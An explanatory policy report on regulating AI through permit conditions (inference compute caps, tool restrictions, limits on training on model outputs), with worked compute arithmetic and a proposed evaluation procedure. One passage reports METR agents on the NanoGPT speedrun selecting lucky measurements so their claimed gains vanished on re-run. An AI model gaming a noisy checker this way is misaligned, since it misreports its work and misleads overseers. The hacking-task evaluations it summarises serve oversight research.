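# Permit conditions on inference compute, tool access and training on model outputs

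## What permit conditions are and why training limits leave a gap

A permit, or licence, is official permission to develop, run or release an AI model. A permit condition is a duty or limit that the holder must observe to keep the permit valid, much as a factory's operating licence may cap its emissions. The authority issuing the permit could cap the computation the holder uses to run the model, restrict the tools the model may use, and forbid training new models on its outputs.

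No known permit regime combines conditions on inference compute, tool access and training on model outputs. The main current laws classify AI models by how much compute was used to train them, but a developer can make a model considerably more capable after training ends.

### Training, inference and how to count them

A language model consists largely of parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In training, the developer starts with random parameters and has computers adjust them repeatedly so that the model gets better at predicting an enormous quantity of text. Inference is the use of the finished model to produce replies to prompts, and it doesn't change the parameters. During both training and inference, the model processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words.

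Engineers count computing work in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number a machine carries out each second. A regulator can limit the total amount of work, in FLOP, or its speed, in FLOP/s, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU*, their review of proposed international agreements.

Two rules of thumb cover most of the arithmetic. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, because each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. ("Active" matters because many models send each token through only some of their parameters.) Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token: the same 2 to make a prediction, and about 4 more to work out how each parameter should change. With N for active parameters, D for training tokens and T for tokens read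 or written in use:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

inference compute ≈ 2 × N × T

Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A reply of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP. An agent that works through 10 million tokens on one hard task uses 2 × 10^18 FLOP, one three-millionth of the training compute. Setting the two formulas equal gives T = 3D, so inference across all users matches this model's training compute after 30 trillion tokens.

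Both rules are approximate because they leave out most of the compute used for attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. That compute grows with the length of the text, so the 2 FLOP figure is too low for very long inputs.

### What a developer can add after training

According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern models while they run, capability now grows during deployment in several ways. Developers can let a model reason for longer, or sample many answers and keep the best. They can also add scaffolding, which is software that plans steps, stores notes, calls tools and runs the model repeatedly. A tool is any other software or equipment the model can act through, such as a code runner, a browser or a laboratory robot.

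The scaffolding passes the model a goal, the model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the result, and the model writes its next command. The model's parameters do not change, but a model that could only write a program can now run it, read the error message and try again. Ansari attributes such an agent's capability as much to the scaffolding as to the model.

In distillation, a developer collects the outputs of one model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, on them. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes the common case, in which a small student learns to mimic a larger and more powerful teacher.

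The student can also end up stronger than the teacher. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, explains how, using the example of AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from the AI laboratory DeepMind. The starting network could estimate which moves were good from a board position. DeepMind added a search that called the network thousands of times to look ahead, which made a stronger player that needed far more computation, and had two copies of that player play each other in 25,000 games. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search would choose. The updated network could do some of what had previously required the search, and the cycle could be repeated. It helps that Go has a clear winner. Ord thinks the approach suits mathematics and programming, where a developer can check the answer, and is more tentative about essays and other work without a right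 answer.

Compute used to run one model can therefore add lasting capability to the next, if the next is trained on the first model's outputs. A permit that caps only inference compute, or restricts only training on outputs, leaves the other part of this process unregulated.

### Granting a permit and attaching conditions to it

An authority decides whether to grant a permit based on what it knows at the time, such as the developer's plans and perhaps some test results. Conditions govern what the permit holder does from then on. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes several ways to combine permits and conditions. A regulator could issue one licence before development begins and require the developer to meet conditions throughout training and deployment to keep it. It could instead license each stage separately. In Smith's example, Microsoft would hold a licence for its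 data centres, while OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to release it. The regulator could also license only deployment, and refuse the licence to anyone who had trained the model unsafely.

Smith wants duties to continue after release because even leading developers find capabilities and safety problems in deployed models that evaluation missed. Smith therefore suggests that holders monitor inputs and outputs and report what they find. The other requirements Smith lists are security against theft and testing for dangerous capabilities. Smith does not list inference caps, tool restrictions or output-training rules (conditions that forbid or regulate training on a model's outputs). These are more intrusive than monitoring because they limit what the holder may do even when nothing has gone wrong.

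### How an old model gets past a training limit

Suppose a country forbids training runs above 10^25 FLOP without a permit but lets existing models, called grandfathered models, stay in use. The grandfathered model in the worked example took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below the limit, so a regulator who looks only at training compute has no further questions for its holder. The holder can still get more capability from it in at least three ways.

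| What the holder does | Effect on the training count | Condition that would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the model longer on each task, or samples many more answers | None | Inference cap |
| Connects the model to a browser, a code runner or laboratory equipment | None | Restriction on tool access |
| Trains a successor on the model's outputs | None for the old model; the successor has its own count, which may also stay below the limit | Output-training rule |

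Ord estimates that scaling up a 10^24 FLOP model's inference 10,000 times might make it perform like a 10^27 FLOP model, although many techniques stop helping well before that. Maldonado observes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that distillation and related methods yield smaller models that inherit much of a larger model's behaviour at a fraction of its cost. A permit holder can also combine these routes by running the old model at length, with tools, to produce better training data for a successor than the old model could write unaided.

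Ord sees serious problems with counting inference compute towards the threshold. Training thresholds identify dangerous models, whereas a threshold that included inference would depend on how a model was used, so the same model would be above it for some users and below it for others. Ord's fallback is a lower training threshold for models that developers have trained to benefit from heavy inference, though this would make the rules more complex and less clear-cut.

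A permit condition handles the difficulty better because it applies to a named holder and is meant to govern use. However, someone must monitor that use for as long as the permit lasts. A condition also works only if the holder controls the model. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone with suitable hardware can run it for any length of time, with any tools.

Maldonado would replace fixed compute figures with a definition based on capabilities, which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation would keep up to date. That would catch some models that training compute figures miss, but permits would still need conditions, because a capability test runs the model with a certain amount of inference and a certain set of tools. A permit holder who later allows ten times as much inference or ten times as many tools is operating a system that the testers did not evaluate.

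### What the law covers in December 2026

Four laws with a clear training threshold are on the books, and two of them have yet to take effect.

| Law | Training compute above | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | In force, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| California, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 10^26 FLOP | In force since 1 January 2026 |
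| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027, with audit duties a year later |

In the EU, a general-purpose model above the training-compute threshold counts as having "high impact capabilities" and therefore as posing systemic risk. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page shows that the 2026 amendments left this threshold unchanged. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on its capabilities, so the gap is narrower in the EU than it would be under the threshold alone.

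Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the duties that follow: evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its hardware secure. The Commission can now enforce these duties. It may evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Even so, the system relies on notification and supervision, and providers do not apply for permission that comes with conditions attached.

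The training compute counted toward California's threshold includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications as well as the original run, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A developer can therefore push a grandfathered model over the threshold by continuing to train it, but not by running it for longer.

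New York's governor signed an amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how closely the amended act tracks California's law. The amendments also dropped distilled models from the act's scope. Illinois comes nearest to requiring a permit. From January, the developers its law covers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid a fee (DLA Piper, 2026). They must file before they can operate, but no official decides whether the model may run.

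None of this limits inference. Ansari compared the EU Act, the 2023 US executive order (since revoked) and the UK's emerging, non-statutory code of practice, and found that all three tie obligations to training compute and none puts an obligation on inference. However, Article 55 of the EU Act requires providers to assess systemic risks that stem from the use of a model, so a provider who learned that very long runs made its model dangerous would have to respond. The article sets no figure for inference and does not restrict tools or training on outputs. Ansari's comparison does not cover the US states, where legislation centres on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

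The thresholds are also becoming outdated. Maldonado reports that no model on the market had crossed 10^26 FLOP when the US government first used that figure in 2023, and cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Some models below the threshold also raise concerns. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites US government tests that found DeepSeek's models, which are below California's threshold, far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable American ones. From 2027, California's technology department must report each year on whether to revise the definitions.

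South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) describes a draft decree with a 10^26 FLOP threshold, but Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* reports that the signed decree left out provisions announced during drafting, so it may not include that threshold.

Almost all measures closer to a real permit are still proposals. Senate negotiators want the federal government to have the power to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, and their draft would override state AI laws. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposed international agreements on frontier AI. Four would require an authority's approval before a training run, and two would license developers or users. Private contracts already include a rule similar to the permit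 condition on output training, since AI companies' terms of service restrict what customers may train on their models' outputs.

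## Measuring how much a model gains from more inference compute

A regulator who wants to cap inference compute first needs to estimate what the cap would prevent. The basic experiment is to give the same model increasingly large compute budgets on the same tasks and record how its score changes. Results differ enormously between tasks, and also depend on how the tester spends the extra compute and whether anyone can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

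### Ways to spend more on one task

A model can reason for longer before it answers, writing out intermediate steps and starting again when one looks wrong. At a typical 50 tokens a second, ten minutes of reasoning produces 30,000 tokens (Rybin, *Understanding LLM math capabilities via search*).

The user can also run the same prompt many times and keep one answer. An automatic checker might pick it, for example by running submitted code against a set of tests. Without a checker, the user can take a majority vote or have a second model score the answers. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, call this parallel scaling, as opposed to sequential scaling, which lengthens a single attempt. Some methods combine the two by branching partway through an attempt.

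A long agent run can last for hours or days and is mostly sequential. Its record eventually outgrows the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Testers deal with this through compaction, in which the model replaces the record of its earlier steps with a summary.

### Repeated attempts and the need for a checker

Suppose one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so:

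probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Rybin estimates that GPT-5.5-Pro, an OpenAI model, has about a 0.4% chance of solving a minor open problem in mathematics in a single attempt. At that rate, 100 attempts give a 33% chance of at least one correct proof, 250 give 63%, and 1,000 give 98%.

But those 1,000 attempts contain about 4 correct proofs and 996 wrong ones, and the user has to find the correct ones. A perfect proof checker will identify them. A checker that wrongly accepts 1% of bad proofs passes about 10 bad ones along with the 4 good ones. Without a checker, the user picks at random and is right 0.4% of the time, the same as with a single attempt. Voting doesn't help either, because an answer that appears 4 times in 1,000 attempts is unlikely to be the most common.

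METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, quotes *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 paper by Bradley Brown and colleagues. The paper found that the share of problems solved by at least one attempt kept rising as the number of attempts grew by four orders of magnitude. Without an automatic checker, majority voting and scoring models stopped helping after several hundred attempts.

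The formula is too optimistic when p is an average over many problems, because the model may be unable to solve some of them at all. METR also quotes figures for AlphaCode, an older programming system, which solved over 15% of problems with 1,000 tries each and over 30% with a million. If every problem had been equally hard, 15% at 1,000 tries would imply near-certain success at a million. A regulator therefore has to measure the curve rather than calculate it from a single-attempt score.

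Better checkers can also raise the curve later. *Large Language Monkeys* counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, and *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) treats one correct attempt among several as a sign that stronger verification could improve the results. A permit holder who writes a better checker may get better results from an old model without changing its parameters.

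### Measurements on fixed models

The broadest set of measurements comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five sets of test tasks. Each model attempted every task five times under each of two conditions. In one condition the model was told whether each answer was correct, and in the other it was told only that its answer had been saved. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but software ended the run if three answers in a row were much the same.

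| Test | Usual budget, tokens | Budget in the experiment | Increase | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 10 times | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 78 times | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4 times | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9 times | 0.3 |
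| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 625 times | 0.3 |

The two software tests appear to gain little from more compute, partly because their usual budgets were already large and the experiment barely extended them. They gain more over a wider range. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25%. By contrast, HealthBench scores barely improved when the budget grew 625-fold. The averages for mathematics and expert questions hide large differences between models, and the mathematics test had only 12 problems.

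On the expert questions, further submissions added 25 points when the model received feedback on whether it was right, and 9 points without feedback. Even the lower figure overstates the model's performance, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as correct if any of its answers was. When they counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most of the tests.

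They also compared one long run with ten shorter runs sharing the same total budget, again counting a task as solved if any run solved it. The ten short runs did much better on expert questions (61% against 42%) and medical conversations (78% against 50%), but only slightly better on the other three tests. Those two tests are also the ones where a real user would find it hardest to pick out the right answer. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and a few did worse.

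#### Hacking tasks

Cybersecurity has produced the clearest gains, and it matters more to a permit authority than exam questions do. A hacking agent usually finds out quickly whether an attack worked, so it doesn't need a separate checker. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that AISI and the security company Irregular ran on models from November 2025 and earlier. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Older models levelled off at smaller budgets.

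McFadyen and colleagues reanalysed a larger set of these results, covering ten models and 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

AISI also expresses the results as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. For the best models in its analysis, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation, since AISI gives the longest task in the suite as 12 hours. Still, a regulator who had tested these models only at the smaller budget would have badly underestimated what they could do.

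#### A case where more spending bought little

METR got a much less dramatic result on an AI research task, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which programmers compete to train a small language model in the least time. In six expensive runs, agents looked for improvements to the March 2026 record of about 86 seconds. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) compares their progress with that of human contributors, who need very roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. After more than $10,000 of spending, the agents had achieved only what people could have done for $3,000 or less.

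The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR re-ran their final programs, because the agents had picked out lucky measurements. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real but modest improvements. The task had a checker, but it was noisy, and thousands of attempts against a noisy checker will turn up false successes. METR also thinks its set-up was inefficient. In most runs, the agents' experiments accounted for 70–90% of the spending, so metering only model inference would have missed most of the computing.

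### Long runs on one open problem

Suppose an agent works on one open problem in mathematics for three days and then finds a proof. At Rybin's 50 tokens a second, a single stream of reasoning would produce about 13 million tokens in that time, and agents working in parallel could produce many times that.

A test that stopped after an afternoon would record such a run as a failure. But a regulator can't tell from one success how much the extra days contributed without shorter runs on the same problem for comparison. After one of its internal models disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart, OpenAI (2026) verified the proof and then, in May, measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of inference compute.

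Rybin calculates that solving the unit-distance problem cost less than $100, but that figure excludes the model's attempts at the other Erdős problems OpenAI tried it on. Mathematics also suits long runs unusually well, because experts or software can check a finished proof.

### Can inference undo a training threshold?

Ord's warning that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might be made to perform like one trained with 10^27 rests on an exchange rate between the two kinds of compute. Earlier research suggested that ten times as much inference often helps as much as three to ten times as much training. Ord takes a value within that range and counts in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

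effective training compute = actual training compute + 0.7 × increase in inference

Multiplying inference compute by 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, adds 2.8 orders of magnitude to the model's original 10^24 FLOP and brings it to 10^26.8, or nearly 10^27 FLOP. A user with a few important problems could use 100,000 times the normal amount of inference on those and run everything else as usual.

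Ord himself replies that many techniques reach a plateau, beyond which extra inference doesn't help. A model of GPT-4's generation might waste most of the compute if given 100,000 times its usual amount, and getting past the plateau takes substantial research. But Ord expected that research to go quickly, citing OpenAI's o3, which made use of 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

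Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tested the argument against public benchmark results. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with around 10^24 FLOP could match the 70% score of models trained with ten times as much compute only by using many more tokens. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that saving one order of magnitude of training compute takes 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute. The token counts given for that comparison, 1.6 million and 111,300, differ by a factor of about 14, which is closer to 1.2 orders of magnitude. Either figure is close to Ord's exchange rate.

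Ruiloba Portilla also found that gains plateaued in every half-year of model releases examined. On most of the benchmarks, later models could use more tokens before the gains stopped. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that Ord's worry about giving a deployed model more inference compute is weaker than it seemed, and that training thresholds remain useful.

That conclusion needs some caution. Most of the curves connect the best results from different models rather than tracking one model as its budget grows. They also leave out repeated attempts at a question with selection among the answers, as Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges, and the benchmarks consist mostly of questions with short answers. In AISI's hacking tests, which kept each model fixed and gave it tools, none of the ten models had plateaued at 50 million tokens.

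How much a model gains from more inference compute seems to depend a good deal on its age. AISI says that until recently many models levelled off quickly because they lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes, and that this began to change with the models of November 2025. McFadyen and colleagues saw the same pattern in mathematics, where the two oldest models stopped improving first. The reply that gains plateau is therefore fairly convincing for a grandfathered model from 2024, but much less so for a 2026 model that its developer trained to work through long tasks. Nobody in these studies increased a single model's inference compute 10,000-fold and showed that it matched a model with a thousand times the training compute, so Ord's full example remains a projection from smaller steps.

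#### Cost as a limit

Later, in *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord put more weight on cost, arguing that inference scaling is poor value because costs rise very steeply, though a test that ignores cost may not show this. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one index of model ability falls by a median factor of 73 a year, although the figure varies widely with the score chosen.

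Much of that fall in cost comes from newer models that do the same work with fewer or cheaper tokens. The holder of a grandfathered model doesn't get those savings and benefits only from cheaper hardware and better software for running the model. Cost will probably keep casual users away from very long runs, but it offers little protection against a government or a criminal group that needs to succeed only once.

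Rising token use is also poor evidence of rising capability. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates models that cost more relative to a person doing the same task from models that take on larger tasks. A permit holder whose token use has tripled may only have given its model longer documents. The regulator has to run the same tasks at different token budgets to find out whether the model gains from more inference compute.

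### A test procedure for a regulator

The regulator should choose tasks that resemble the harm the permit is meant to prevent, and some of them need to be long. AISI estimates that an agent uses roughly thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. One of its simulated network attacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A small token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are often the ones a regulator cares about.

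The tasks also need to be hard enough that success rates can keep rising with more compute. AISI reports near-100% success for two recent models on its longest hacking tasks, even at 2.5 million tokens. A curve that flattens near 100% has reached the limit of the test, and the model may still gain a lot from more compute on harder tasks.

#### Which budgets to test

A reasonable series for agent tasks is 2.5 million, 10 million, 50 million and 250 million tokens, with a few runs of a billion on the hardest tasks. The series should extend well beyond the holder's stated normal use. Noam Brown argues in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that companies' safety frameworks should account for realistic high-compute use, and a permit authority has the same reason to test such use. For the model with 100 billion active parameters in the earlier example, 50 million tokens takes about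 10^19 FLOP, less than 1/500,000 of its training compute.

The expense is manageable with a limit of 50 million tokens per run. AISI's runs with that limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so five runs on each of 100 tasks would cost around $5,000. At $60 per 50 million tokens, a single billion-token run could cost $1,200, so only a few tasks should get one.

At each budget, the tester should try one long run and several shorter ones, with and without correctness feedback. The model should have the tools the permit would allow, because tools can change the result as much as tokens do. The tester should use both standard scaffolding and the best available. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept their methods simple and regard their results as a lower bound.

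The regulator should tell the agent its budget and test at least some of the smaller budgets in separate runs. Estimating results for smaller budgets from one very long run, by noting when the model first succeeded, saves money. But METR warns that the two approaches are comparable only if the agent behaves the same way whatever budget it expects. A person with a week for a task plans differently from a person with a day, and an agent may too.

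#### How to find the plateau

McFadyen and colleagues measure how steeply the curve is still rising at the largest budget, B, by comparing the score there with the score at half that budget:

slope at the top = (score at B − score at B/2) / log10(2)

The slope is the gain in score, in percentage points, per tenfold increase in tokens. A slope below 1 counts as weak growth. A model that scores 40% at 25 million tokens and 43% at 50 million has a slope of about 10, so it is far from a plateau.

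A slope of 1 is a difference of 0.3 points over the final doubling. In a test of 100 tasks with five runs each, that is one or two runs out of 500, so chance could easily determine the result. Even if no run succeeds in the final doubling, a standard statistical upper bound on the slope is about 2. Two doublings in a row without a new success lower the bound to about 1. Both bounds assume that all 500 runs are independent, but five runs at the same task are not, so a careful regulator would want more tasks. It should also plot the longest tasks separately, since a flat average can hide late successes on a few of them.

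The regulator should then look at how the failed runs ended. On three of the five tests in McFadyen and colleagues' main experiment, at least 92% of unsolved runs stopped because the model kept submitting the same answer, and hardly any ran out of tokens. Better scaffolding might have pushed the model to try something else. Time limits and caps on the number of steps can also make performance appear to level off when more compute would still improve it.

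Irregular proposes a cheaper guide, the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that worked. It usually falls as the budget grows, then rises as runs with no chance of success continue. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible place to stop if the aim is to save money. It is too low for measuring dangerous capabilities, because an attacker who needs one success may be willing to spend well beyond it.

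If the curve is still rising at the largest budget the regulator can afford, the regulator should treat the score as a minimum when deciding on the permit. A rising curve is also a reason to keep any inference cap at or below the largest budget tested. AISI is working on ways to predict high-budget results from lower-budget runs, but a regulator shouldn't rely on such forecasts until someone has checked them against actual high-budget runs.

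#### When to test again

A model needs retesting even if it hasn't changed, because the methods for using it improve. Compaction let models work productively past the limits of their context windows, and a better checker can get a usable result from many answers that are mostly wrong. The regulator should repeat the test when the permit holder changes its scaffolding, raises its budgets or adds a tool, and when researchers publish a method that makes much better use of long runs. The regulator shouldn't just wait for the holder to report a change, since outsiders may find the better method first.

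No study here measures how quickly a fixed model's plateau moves, so any interval for retesting is a judgement. AISI estimated that the time horizons of leading models on its hacking tasks had been doubling every 4.7 months, but that figure includes gains from new models, and a grandfathered model should improve more slowly. Six months is a reasonable starting point for a recent model, and the regulator can lengthen the interval if two rounds of testing with up-to-date scaffolding find no change. To keep the cost down, it can rerun only the tasks the model failed last time, at the two largest budgets, and return to the full series if the model now succeeds at any of them.

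## Writing a limit on inference compute

A regulator that has tested a model at several budgets knows roughly what the model can do with each. To turn one of those budgets into a permit condition, the regulator has to pick a unit, decide whether the limit applies to each task, each second or a whole period, and say which computation counts. The last decision is the hardest, because users can split one piece of work into many.

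### Choosing a unit

| Unit | What it limits well | What it misses | Who carries the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Long reasoning and repeated attempts by one named model | Work by other models and by tools | Few people, since many hosts already bill by the token |
| FLOP | Total computing across models of any size | Better methods that need less computing | The host, which has to estimate operations and keep records |
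| FLOP/s | A very large cluster working on one thing | Slow runs that go on for weeks | Hosts of large clusters, especially at busy hours |
| Chip-hours | Use of a known set of chips | Faster chips and more efficient software | Hosts with old chips or poor software |
| Money | Casual heavy use | Falling prices, and companies that own their chips | Customers who pay retail prices |

If a permit names a single model, tokens and FLOP are nearly interchangeable. For the model in the earlier examples, with 100 billion active parameters, 10 million tokens take 2 × 10^18 FLOP. A token limit shared by several models restricts computing much less evenly, because a model ten times the size does ten times the computing for each token. The drafter also has to decide how to count text that the model reads repeatedly. An agent sends its growing record back to the model at every step, and hosts often store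 the intermediate results to avoid recomputing them. It makes sense to count a token each time the host computes it, but not when the host reuses a stored result.

Both units can leave out work done outside the model, such as the experiments that METR's agents ran. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considers individual models poor targets for regulation partly for this reason. A limit in FLOP can cover the whole system, including any second model that checks answers and any experiments the agent runs on AI chips.

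A limit stated in FLOP needs a definition of FLOP. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft treaty by Miotti and Wasil (2023), defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers. AI chips mostly compute with shorter numbers, so a literal reading would leave out most of the arithmetic. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe training compute as a number of "computational operations". This wording would also suit an inference cap because it doesn't depend on the number format.

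Chip-hours and money work better as cross-checks than as the limit itself. An H100, the Nvidia chip that many proposals use as a yardstick, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at peak, or 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. Chips generating text usually run well below their peak, so a host that improves its software gets more inference out of the same chip-hours. A limit in dollars allows more inference whenever compute prices fall.

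### Per task, per second or in total

Suppose a user makes 1,000 parallel attempts at one problem and each attempt takes 10 million tokens. The job uses 2 × 10^21 FLOP. If each attempt runs at 50 tokens a second, the job lasts a little over two days and runs at 10^16 FLOP/s, which is the peak speed of just ten H100s.

A per-task cap of 10^20 FLOP would end this job after 50 attempts. A per-task cap is the only kind aimed directly at very long runs and mass retries, the uses that make an old model more capable than its tests suggested. It does nothing about harm that takes little compute per item, such as thousands of fraudulent messages. The burden falls on people with hard problems. Ord expects extra inference to help most where people would need methodical reasoning or a long time, and much valuable research fits that description. The regulator also has to know what the compute is used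 for. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) makes this objection to broad compute regulation in general, calling it more intrusive than checking whether a large training run is under way.

A cap on FLOP/s limits how much computing a holder can use to run a system at once, and so how many copies can act together. That matters if defenders need time to respond. But a user who runs at a hundredth of the speed for a hundred days gets as much computing as one who runs at full speed for a day, and the 1,000-attempt job uses computing far too slowly to come near any limit that a large host could operate under. The cap also has to cover all of a holder's sites together because, as Ord points out, developers can spread inference across locations much more easily than training.

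A cap on total compute over a month or a year is the easiest to meter. It limits the overall scale of use, including how many outputs the holder can produce for training a successor. Its weakness is that it doesn't restrict how much of the total goes to a single job. The 1,000-attempt job uses as much compute as 10 million ordinary replies of 1,000 tokens, so a service that sends that many replies a day could make room for it by cutting its other use that month by about 3%. The holder would probably ration by price, and ordinary customers would lose access before a well-funded user with one dangerous project did.

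For a grandfathered model, then, the per-task cap has to do most of the work, with a total as a backstop.

### What counts as one task

The simplest definition treats each request to the model as a task, but it fails because the user in the example can send 1,000 requests. Counting by session isn't much better, because an agent can write a summary of its progress, close the session and continue from the summary in a new one. Counting by account combines the unrelated work of a company's whole staff, and a determined user can still open several accounts.

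A definition based on the goal comes closest to what the regulator cares about, but someone has to infer the goal. A user who wants to break into a network can ask for a scan and attack code separately, and neither request reveals the plan. So the definition also needs signs that the holder can observe. Two pieces of work probably belong together if the same people ordered them, if one reuses the other's outputs or notes, or if someone combines the results.

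With those signs, the common cases are fairly manageable:

- Parallel attempts at one problem are one task, and the failures count, since the user needed them to get the success.
- Resumed work belongs to the original task if it draws on the earlier notes, even if a person has rewritten them.
- Parts of a larger job belong together once someone assembles them, so the holder may learn only afterwards that the job went over the limit.

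The definition also needs a time window. Without one, a company that has spent years improving the same program would count as working on a single endless task. A 30-day window avoids that, but it gives a user who is willing to wait a new compute allowance about twelve times a year.

No definition of a task covers independent users who happen to try the same thing, so a per-task cap treats a thousand users who make one attempt each as a thousand small tasks. Together, they have the same chance of at least one success as one user who makes a thousand attempts, provided the attempts are independent and the users can recognise a success.

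### Aguirre's limits on total compute and speed

Anthony Aguirre's proposal counts compute backwards from an output, which avoids guessing at goals. Its limits are in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, and its definitions are in the essay's *Appendixes*.

The basic concept is the compute causal graph, which contains every computation that could have changed a given output. It includes the inference that produced the output, the training of the model and the preparation of the training data. If some of that data came from another model, the count continues into that model's history. The count stops where a person has made a significant change to the input. Two quantities follow:

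Output Compute = all the computation in the output's causal graph, in FLOP

Inference Compute Rate = compute used to produce the next output / time between the two outputs

Aguirre would cap Output Compute at 10^27 FLOP and the Inference Compute Rate at 10^20 FLOP/s. The caps would bind the companies that build and host models, not end users. Hosts would report their figures for any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s, at first as good-faith quarterly estimates. A system over either cap would be illegal until governments agreed internationally to lift that cap.

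Aguirre estimates that 10^18 FLOP/s is about 1,000 H100s doing inference, so the ceiling is about 100,000 H100s at peak speed. Koopmanschap and Barten put the power draw of 10,000 such chips at about 10 MW, so a facility at the ceiling would draw about 100 MW. The model in the worked example needs 10^13 FLOP/s to write 50 tokens a second, so the ceiling would allow 10 million copies to write at once. The job with 1,000 parallel attempts would use one ten-thousandth of the allowed compute.

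The cap on Output Compute is just as loose for an old model. Each output from the example model includes 6 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, which leaves more than 99% of the 10^27 FLOP cap for inference. A host running at the speed ceiling would need almost four months to use the remainder on one output.

These figures are far too high to hold a grandfathered model at the level a regulator has tested. Aguirre chose them for a different purpose, to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and concedes that a compute limit is a blunt tool that, unless quite low, is unlikely to prevent AI powerful enough to cause serious disruption.

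#### The earlier version of the idea

An earlier proposal on the internet forum LessWrong would also have counted everything behind a result, measuring the size of a large AI run's "compute graph" by adding up all computations in the run's causal history since September 2021. That history included base models and any models that had generated training data, and the count was recursive, as in Aguirre's version. Inspectors would have had to oversee runs above one threshold, and runs above a higher threshold would have been forbidden by default.

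The LessWrong proposal also gave each number format a weight. A multiplication of 8-bit numbers counted as 1 standard FLOP, a 4-bit one as 0.7 and a 32-bit one as 1.3. The exact weights were negotiable, but a table like this would stop a permit holder from escaping the limit by switching formats.

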